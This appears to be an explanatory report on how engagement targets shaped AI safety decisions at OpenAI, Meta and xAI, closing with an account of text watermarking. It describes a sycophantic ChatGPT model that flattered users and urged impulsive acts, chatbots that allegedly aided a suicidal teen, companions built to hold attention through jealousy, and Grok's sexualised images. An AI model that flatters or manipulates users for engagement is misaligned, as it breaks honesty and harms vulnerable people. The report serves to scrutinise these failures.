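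Managers could clear the backlog without hiring anyone in two ways. They could tell each reviewer to handle 500 cases a day, which would cut the time for each from about two and a half minutes to just under one. Or they could raise the classifier's threshold until it flags only 4,000 cases a day. The queue would then disappear, but the other 6,000 cases a day would still go unread, and there would no longer be any record of them. Raising the threshold is a veto if the person who did it knew what the missing cases contained and did it to stay within budget, even though it looks like a success because every flagged case gets a prompt and careful review.

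A cost target can also restrict what reviewers decide, even when they review every case. An insurer might use software to forecast how many days of nursing care each patient will need, and have staff review each forecast. Managers might also require the total days staff approve to stay within 1% of the software's total. For 100 patients with a forecast of 20 days each, the total is 2,000 days, so reviewers can add at most 20, enough to give six patients three more days each. If a seventh patient needs three more days, a reviewer has to take at least one day from another patient, however strong the medical evidence is.

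## How did user approval scores override testers' warnings at OpenAI?

Before each update to ChatGPT, OpenAI had experienced staff talk to the new model at length to see how it behaved, a step it called a "vibe check". OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some of these testers' unease. Its published post-mortem and its employees' accounts to reporters document the decision almost step by step.

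### How thumbs-up data changed the model

OpenAI updates its models with further training, which ends with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users.

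The new signal made sense because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. On the primary signal, a candid answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. On the thumbs signal, the candid answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The better answer depends on how much the thumbs signal counts:

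| Weight of the thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the weight passes one third, training starts to favour flattery, even though the primary signal still scores candour higher. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It also suspected that other changes contributed, including better memory of users' past chats. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the flattery emerged when it combined them.

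### The A/B test and the vibe check

Engineers narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary people could pass them all. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had told its models to avoid it and had researchers working on emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

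OpenAI then gave the remaining versions to small groups of users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often users returned had by then become an important measure for the product team.

HH did worse on the vibe check. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

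In its post-mortem, OpenAI gives a milder account than the Times. It says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI also admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The team may have talked about it on Slack without recording it as a finding. But if the Times is right, the decision-makers had access to a specific warning, which makes this a clear veto rather than a borderline one.

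The other three tests are easier to apply because OpenAI admits that it considered the testers' remarks, that it launched because users had responded well, and that it had no other check for the problem.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, because this was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

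OpenAI then promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. But it had withdrawn HH because vocal users found it ridiculous, so user opinion had driven both the release and the withdrawal. OpenAI might have kept a model whose flattery was less obvious.

### Why the A/B test could not show the harm

The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how they used the product. All of these measures can improve when a model flatters people. Someone who comes to depend on ChatGPT for reassurance and returns every day looks like a satisfied customer in this data, so some kinds of harm could improve the test results.

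In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who had agreed to use ChatGPT daily. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these problems, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but a rise in use is still poor evidence that users are better off.

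Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. After a later model came out, OpenAI sampled conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If an A/B test gave the old and new versions to 10,000 people each, and the new version raised that rate by half, about seven people in one group and ten or eleven in the other would show these signs. That difference could easily be chance. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean 280,000 more people showing these signs. But if the share of people returning each day rose from 50% to 52%, the test would show 200 extra returning users, and the product team would probably notice.

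OpenAI would have missed even a large increase in distress, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of it. The trial may also have been too short to reveal delusional conversations, since some users' went on for weeks. OpenAI has not disclosed how long the trial lasted.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that the restored version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, gave "more balanced responses". GG was less extreme than HH, but it was also sycophantic. Altman admitted this on X, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying.

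OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but according to the Times, it kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people until August, when OpenAI replaced it with a less validating model.

In one respect this decision is harder to defend than the release of HH, because OpenAI knowingly kept a milder form of the fault it was apologising for. The testers' warning about HH was open to interpretation, but by the time of the rollback everyone at OpenAI knew what sycophancy looked like, and its chief executive had said publicly that more than one version had the problem. The decision fits the definition of a veto less neatly, though, because better coding is not in itself a target for growth or ease of use. The evidence for the motive is also weaker, since OpenAI's post-mortem does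 not mention it. And reverting further would have made ChatGPT worse for the many people who used it for technical work.

### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. The MIT lab found it significantly better in simulated crises, but it faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

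Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o, but within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying customers. OpenAI restored a model with a known fault because people missed it. The safety router gave that model's users some protection, as OpenAI noted, but only from late September.

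In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told the Times that in his message to staff, he said the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and warned that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The target made the safer model's lack of appeal an urgent business problem, though it did not require anyone to weaken a safeguard, since making a product more useful may also attract more users. The target also helps explain why, two months later, OpenAI might have cared so much if the router was driving users away. No published evidence directly connects the two decisions.

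OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because that shows they find ChatGPT useful. In its account of how it writes rules for its models, OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. These aims are reasonable, but the return rate can't show whether OpenAI is meeting them, because it counts a student who comes back for help with algebra the same as a lonely person who can't stop talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI would need a separate measure of how its users are doing.

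Altman announced in mid-October that OpenAI would relax its restrictions on ChatGPT. Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* quotes him acknowledging that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental health problems. He argued that OpenAI could now safely relax them in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. Users also gained a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one.

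Altman openly gave a product reason, so whether this was a veto depends on whether the new protections protected users as well as the old restrictions did. Outside tests of GPT-5 partly support him, but they also found the model weakest in long conversations and with people who felt addicted to chatbots, where a warmer personality seems most likely to cause problems. OpenAI did not publish evidence that its tools had fixed these weaknesses before it relaxed the rules.

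OpenAI did not always give in to user demand. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, despite renewed protests. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, so retiring it would do the company much less harm than in August.

### What became of adult mode

Altman also planned to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He wanted it to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, had already noted that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode". It also ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

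OpenAI's staff had already argued about adult choice in 2020, when they disagreed over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of her colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

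There is a good case for letting adults choose, because most who want a warm or sexually explicit chatbot will come to no harm, and restricting everyone to protect a few would deprive the rest. But an age check would let through nearly all adults who are prone to delusional thinking. Mental health professionals told the Times that such people are especially vulnerable to constant validation, and that studies suggest they could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

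The age check did not reliably keep children out either. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the check classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. At that rate, up to 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users could have gained access. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

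OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. In September, adult mode still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI launched a separate version for minors with stronger safeguards in August, according to CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026).

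In this case the existing safeguard, a ban on erotica, stayed in place even though the chief executive had publicly announced a plan to lift it. The objectors had support that the HH testers lacked, including a measured error rate and a unanimous vote. Investors also sided with them, but may have worried mostly about OpenAI's reputation, so it is hard to know whether the safety argument would have won alone.

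### Did OpenAI loosen its self-harm instructions?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI released HH two weeks after his death, so it cannot have contributed. He may have used GG in his last weeks.

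In October 2025, the family also alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened its instructions on self-harm to keep users engaged, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). Readers can compare this claim with the instructions using the 2025 *Model Spec* and excerpts quoted by TIME and Futurism.

| Date | What the family alleges | What the instructions contain |
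|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss self-harm | A refusal such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI replaced the refusal with an order to keep talking | The model should not "change or quit the conversation", should give crisis resources when applicable, and must not encourage or enable self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content | Self-harm appears under "risky situations", and the ban on encouraging or enabling it remains |

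The family is right that OpenAI changed the wording, first from telling the model to refuse to telling it to stay in the conversation, and later by moving self-harm to a different category. But neither new version permitted what ChatGPT allegedly did. In the 2025 document's example, a user asks about ways to commit suicide, and the model has to decline, respond with sympathy and suggest a crisis line. An answer that lists methods is marked as a violation. The family's complaint quotes the 2024 ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, though the family argues that the ban contradicted the order to keep talking. The complaint's summary of the 2025 changes omits the ban.

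ChatGPT's behaviour may also have actually changed before or after 8 May. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) states that the company had "not yet used" the document in its current form, although parts of it came from guidance that OpenAI already used in training. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the same when the document came out.

The new approach was not obviously less safe. A flat refusal can leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to, and a sympathetic answer with a crisis number may well help more. The danger is greater in long conversations, where OpenAI acknowledged, after the family sued, that its safeguards could "degrade". An instruction never to end the conversation could then keep a vulnerable person talking to the model after its safeguards have failed. This would be a serious design fault even if OpenAI had written both instructions with good intentions.

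The complaint also cites the timing of Adam's increased use. He went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The February revision might have caused the increase, but so might the late March update or his own worsening state, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The evidence of motive is weaker still. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI instead cited customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom as reasons for the February revision, and said that guardrails against real harm would stay. The published instructions show what changed but not why, so it remains an untested allegation that OpenAI weakened them for the sake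 of engagement.

In its November 2025 court filing, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had not caused it. The company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. These points are relevant to causation, but they do not rule out the family's account, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous help in another.

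In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated so that they could share evidence-gathering and resolve common legal questions together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August another judge appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that campaigning lawyers filed four more suits in October, which they expected to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same week, and cited its models' sycophancy as evidence that the company had tried to manipulate users and increase engagement. No court has yet decided whether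 OpenAI loosened its self-harm instructions to keep people talking.

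## Why did Meta and xAI reject limits on their chatbots and image tools?

Meta's disputes over safeguards began before it had chatbots. In April 2020, when the company was still called Facebook, staff asked chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to approve changes to the News Feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees. One of them wrote down his condition, which made a single measure of user activity decisive.

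### How one metric became a veto

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by how many "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) it expected them to produce. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described the points system behind this metric. A like earned one point, a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other.

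Zuckerberg said publicly that the new ranking would improve users' well-being. Inside the company, staff were also worried because people were commenting and posting less. The ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the ranking favoured.

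One part of the formula, called "downstream MSI", boosted posts that the software predicted people further along a chain of shares would comment on or share again. Limiting this boost reduced coronavirus misinformation by up to 38% in early tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The case against Mark Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook made the change for health and civic posts in spring 2020, and the team responsible for reducing harm asked to extend it to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who briefed Zuckerberg, told colleagues afterwards that he did not think "we could go broad". He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

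The quoted passage gives no figure for "material". Suppose it meant any loss of MSI above 0.5%, and that staff proposed three changes:

| Proposed change | Harmful posts seen | MSI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% fewer | No change | Launch |
| B | 10% fewer | 0.4% lower | Launch |
| C | 40% fewer | 0.6% lower | Reject |

Change C removes four times as many harmful posts as Change B and reduces MSI by one and a half times as much, but it fails. It would fail even if it removed 90% of harmful posts, because any change that reduces MSI by more than the limit fails regardless of its benefit.

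Such a rule also tends to block the most effective changes, because harmful posts spread through the same activity that earns points. Before multipliers, a misleading post with 100 likes, 20 significant comments and ten significant reshares earns 1,000 points, while a family photo with 100 likes and two significant comments earns 160. If Facebook halves the response to the misleading post, it needs about three more such photos to make up the lost points.

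Staff considered Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric before sending proposals to Zuckerberg. For each of the nine proposals they sent him, data scientists listed the likely effects on free speech, Facebook's public image and MSI. One person who later quit complained that the safety staff had to justify their existence "when other teams didn't".

Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever called the leaked documents selective and said the company had applied the ranking change fully to political and health content. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* lists an internal launch notice for a change of this kind. This means Zuckerberg refused to extend a safeguard that Facebook kept for some of its most sensitive subjects. The 38% figure concerned coronavirus posts, which the change already covered, so it doesn't measure what users lost by his refusal.

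Facebook also thought the change might help in emergencies. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal document, describes a month-long test of the change and two other limits on resharing in most of the countries the company ranked as most at risk.

Zuckerberg may have believed that a fall in MSI was itself bad for users. Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, as KVIA reported, and used their answers to set the metric's values. But by summer 2018, many users were telling Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, an executive, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects.

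The refusal of April 2020 was a partial veto. Facebook had tested the safeguard, Zuckerberg had heard the case for it, and Stepanov recorded the product reason for refusing it at the time. The main weakness in the evidence is that the reason is recorded in her words rather than Zuckerberg's.

### What the New Mexico documents contain

In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots that play characters users can befriend or romance. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was already suing the company over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that handing over chatbot records so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible", but the state won access to them at a hearing in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

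The state's filing, which became public in January 2026, quotes employees' emails and messages. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the main ones:

| Date | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Romantic characters under 18, created for adults, are not "advisable or defensible" |
| February 2024 | Employee, name redacted | Zuckerberg wants to block "explicit" chats with at least younger teenagers, and adults' romances with under-18 characters |
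| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wants Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to allow adults "racier conversation" |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and staff are working on romance chatbots open to under-18s |
| Date not reported | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Meta's approach to sexualised companions is unwise |

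Meta's head of global safety, Antigone Davis, agreed with Sinha that staff should push to block the under-18 characters, because allowing them "sexualizes minors". Clegg worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and predicted a public backlash.

The state infers from these records that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. But the records also show that by February, a colleague understood that Zuckerberg shared Sinha's objection to romances between adults and under-18 characters. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, made the same point and accused the state of "cherry-picking". The state chose the excerpts, so the full records might show more or less concern for safety.

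The state has a better case on parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". Zuckerberg himself wrote none of the messages or memos cited in the filing. The employee was reporting what executives had said about his decision, and executives sometimes cite the boss to end an argument. But the account is believable because, according to the meeting summary, Zuckerberg also asked for fewer restrictions.

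His reported ban on "explicit" conversations applied to "at least" younger teenagers, so it was unclear whether it covered a 17-year-old. It also didn't clearly cover romantic conversations that stopped short of describing sex. Parental controls would have given families some protection in both cases.

Someone at Meta therefore probably withheld a safeguard that the company's own staff had argued for. It is less clear whether they did so for a product reason. The passages Reuters quotes give a preference for choice over censorship as the reason, and none mentions a target for users, time spent or revenue.

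### The guideline on "sensual" chats

Meta also had written rules for its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters revealed a leaked internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, its more than 200 pages set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Under one rule, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

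Meta replied that the passage was an error and that it was changing its policies. The passage looks more like a written version of the product plan than a mistake. It fits the March 2024 messages, in which employees described romance chatbots for under-18s as work in progress, and a policy that banned explicit sex but did not restrict romance. Still, mistakes can survive in a document that long, and it is not clear from the leak who approved the passage or why.

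A guideline like this can do more damage than a single bad answer. If the people who rate a chatbot's replies follow it, they will mark a flirtatious reply to a 13-year-old as acceptable, and the model may learn to give more replies like it.

Meta's chatbots exceeded even the limits Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that they included overtly sexualised underage characters and offered sexual role-play to users of all ages. Either Meta never fully implemented those limits or they didn't work. The judge in the New Mexico case later dismissed Meta's surprise at how people had used the chatbots, writing in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that the company should have expected it.

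### How xAI loosened Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In spring 2025 it asked staff who helped to train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would have to work with sexual and violent material. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, trace the waiver to a push to make Grok more popular. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for The Washington Post, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents.

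Musk left his government role that May and became a constant presence at xAI. Two people told the Post that he repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. At the time, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's App Store.

Within weeks, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. In source code from Grok's website, the reporters found instructions for Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous and to always be "a little horny". Instructions for another companion read, "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story".

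These instructions are the best evidence in the xAI case because they are the company's own words, not a former employee's memory. They leave little doubt that xAI designed the companions to hold people's attention and used sex and jealousy to do so. They don't show who approved this approach.

xAI also changed how its staff handled sexual material. It had originally advised several teams to skip such material during reviews, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that had changed, according to two people. One, who worked on the image generator, was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. Another said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

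From spring 2025, the person on the image team often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That figure is one person's impression, but the problem was public by June, when a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, two people said. X usually detected child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, a check that would miss newly edited photographs. In December xAI still built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them.

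The warnings may not have reached everyone who needed them. X's safety teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, a problem that resembled the "structural secrecy" Barkett and colleagues describe. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on theirs. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so a larger team might not have dealt with edited photographs. But in early December, shortly before the riskiest feature was released to the public, three of the senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving.

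On this evidence, xAI's decision to drop the rule about skipping sexual material was probably a veto. The rule had a clear protective purpose, xAI did not replace it with anything similar, and former employees link the change to the company's push to gain users. The launch of image editing on X is a slightly weaker case, because the published accounts don't show whether the person who approved it had received the warnings.

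### Counting the images

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's public account on X posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many were edited photographs of real women whom other users had asked Grok to undress. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) compares two estimates of how many of the images were sexual.

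The higher estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to a total of about 4.6 million images gives the estimate of 3,002,712.

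With a random sample this large, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 30,000 either way, but how the CCDH defined a sexualised image matters much more. It counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. That could include an ordinary picture of an adult in a swimsuit or a picture of someone who had asked Grok to edit their own photograph, so three million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims.

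The New York Times used a narrower measure. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of images were sexual images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days, which is more than two a second. This figure is lower than the other study's, which is unsurprising because the two studies differ in dates and method, and the Times left out men and children.

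The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, this estimate is less certain, and the true number could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 were still available on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Downloads, restrictions and Musk's reply

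Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December. Dodds reported in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that by early February Grok was sixth among free apps in Apple's American store. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

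The timing suggests that the scandal helped Grok gain users, but it does not prove that the sexual images attracted them. Some may have downloaded Grok out of curiosity after reading the news, and Musk was promoting a new model at the same time. The January rise also cannot show what xAI intended the previous summer.

X first restricted image generation on 8 January, limiting it to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, though critics objected that X was now charging for abuse. The following week X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked altering photographs in this way worldwide, but blocked generating new images of this kind only where they were illegal.

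Conger and colleagues found that with these limits in place, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private. xAI promised to restrict the app too where the law required it, but the Post found that users in the United States could still use it to make sexual images of real people.

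Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The CCDH had counted sexualised images of children, including children in bikinis, but had not claimed that they were naked, so his statement does not contradict its findings. He also said that Grok refused to make anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected, xAI fixed the bug at once. But people had got these pictures by simply asking for them in public, and one worker said Grok had been complying since the spring. Neither Musk nor xAI responded to the Post's detailed questions. xAI has since advertised for more safety staff.

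### Choice, censorship or growth?

The heads of both companies appealed to adults' freedom to choose. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted adults to have racier conversations, and Musk defended "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" as similar to what an R-rated film may show. This is a serious argument when it concerns consenting adults and invented characters, as it was for ChatGPT's adult mode.

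The argument about choice does not apply to the decisions that caused the most trouble. When a stranger uploads a woman's photograph to Grok, she has made no choice. Parental controls would have given parents a choice they did not have, without affecting adults' conversations.

The Meta documents offer some evidence that opposition to censorship was a motive, but the wording of the meeting summary leaves room for doubt. According to the summary, Zuckerberg thought the "narrative should be framed around" choice and non-censorship. That might describe a principle he held, but it might equally describe how he wanted Meta to present a decision it had made for other reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2021 that many of his decisions and remarks had shown a hard-line devotion to free speech. It also reported that a former employee had seen his position keep shifting when Facebook was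 considering more censorship in Vietnam, which he then approved. Musk has long attacked rival chatbots as "woke" and promised that Grok would seek the truth. Neither aim explains why a companion should be jealous or revive a flagging conversation.

The pursuit of growth best explains xAI's decisions. It accounts for the metric based on time spent talking to Grok, the companions' instructions and the new approach to sexual material. Several former employees independently described the pressure behind these decisions, and Musk boasted about Grok's place in the app charts while criticism was mounting. Growth explains the image tool less directly, because someone who asked for one edited photograph and left would not obviously do much to raise the metric.

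It is still reasonable to suspect that Meta rejected limits on its chatbots for the sake of growth. Zuckerberg had refused a safeguard in 2020 to protect engagement, and teenagers will probably talk for longer to a companion they find romantic. But the motive in that dispute is weak evidence of the motive in another four years later. The state would have a much stronger argument if it produced a usage target for the companions from early 2024, or a forecast of how many teenage users Meta would have lost by adding parental controls.

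## Why did OpenAI hold back a text watermark when Google released one?

In April 2023, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users what they would do if it hid a detectable mark in the chatbot's writing and a rival did not. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less. OpenAI had a working prototype of such a mark by November 2022 but announced no release until October 2026. Google put a similar mark into its Gemini chatbot in 2024. The published excerpts from Meta's records contain no comparable company estimate of how many users a safeguard might put off.

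A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but someone with the right key can test for it. A teacher with access to the test could check whether an essay probably came from ChatGPT.

### How to hide a mark in word choice

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, proposed hiding a watermark in that draw by using numbers that only look random.

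The server feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a mathematical function, which gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The server then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. (Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, writes the rule as the largest p/(−ln r), which always picks the same token.)

Suppose the next word is either "grey", with a probability of 0.75, or "dull", with a probability of 0.25. If "grey" gets r = 0.5 and "dull" gets r = 0.7, their scores are 0.40 and 0.24, so "grey" is chosen despite its lower r. If "dull" gets r = 0.9 instead, its score rises to 0.66 and it is chosen. An unlikely word needs a very high r to be chosen.

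The exponent 1/p makes each word win with exactly the probability the model gave it. The score for "grey" falls below some value x when r is below x^0.75. Since r is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability x^0.75. The chance that the score lands in a narrow band around x is 0.75 × x^(−0.25) times the width of the band. For "grey" to win there, "dull" must score below x, which has a chance of x^0.25. Multiplying these two chances cancels the powers of x and leaves 0.75 times the width. Adding up all the bands from 0 to 1 gives 0.75, the model's original probability for "grey". The same cancellation works for any number of candidates because their probabilities add up to 1.

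This result is about averages. With a fixed key, the same recent tokens always produce the same numbers, so in the simplest version, repeating a prompt would produce the same answer. Lattimore cites evidence that using these numbers instead of true randomness does not make models worse at their tasks.

### How the detection test works

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recalculates r for each token. If a person wrote the text, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the watermarked model wrote it, they tend to be high, because the server favoured tokens with high values.

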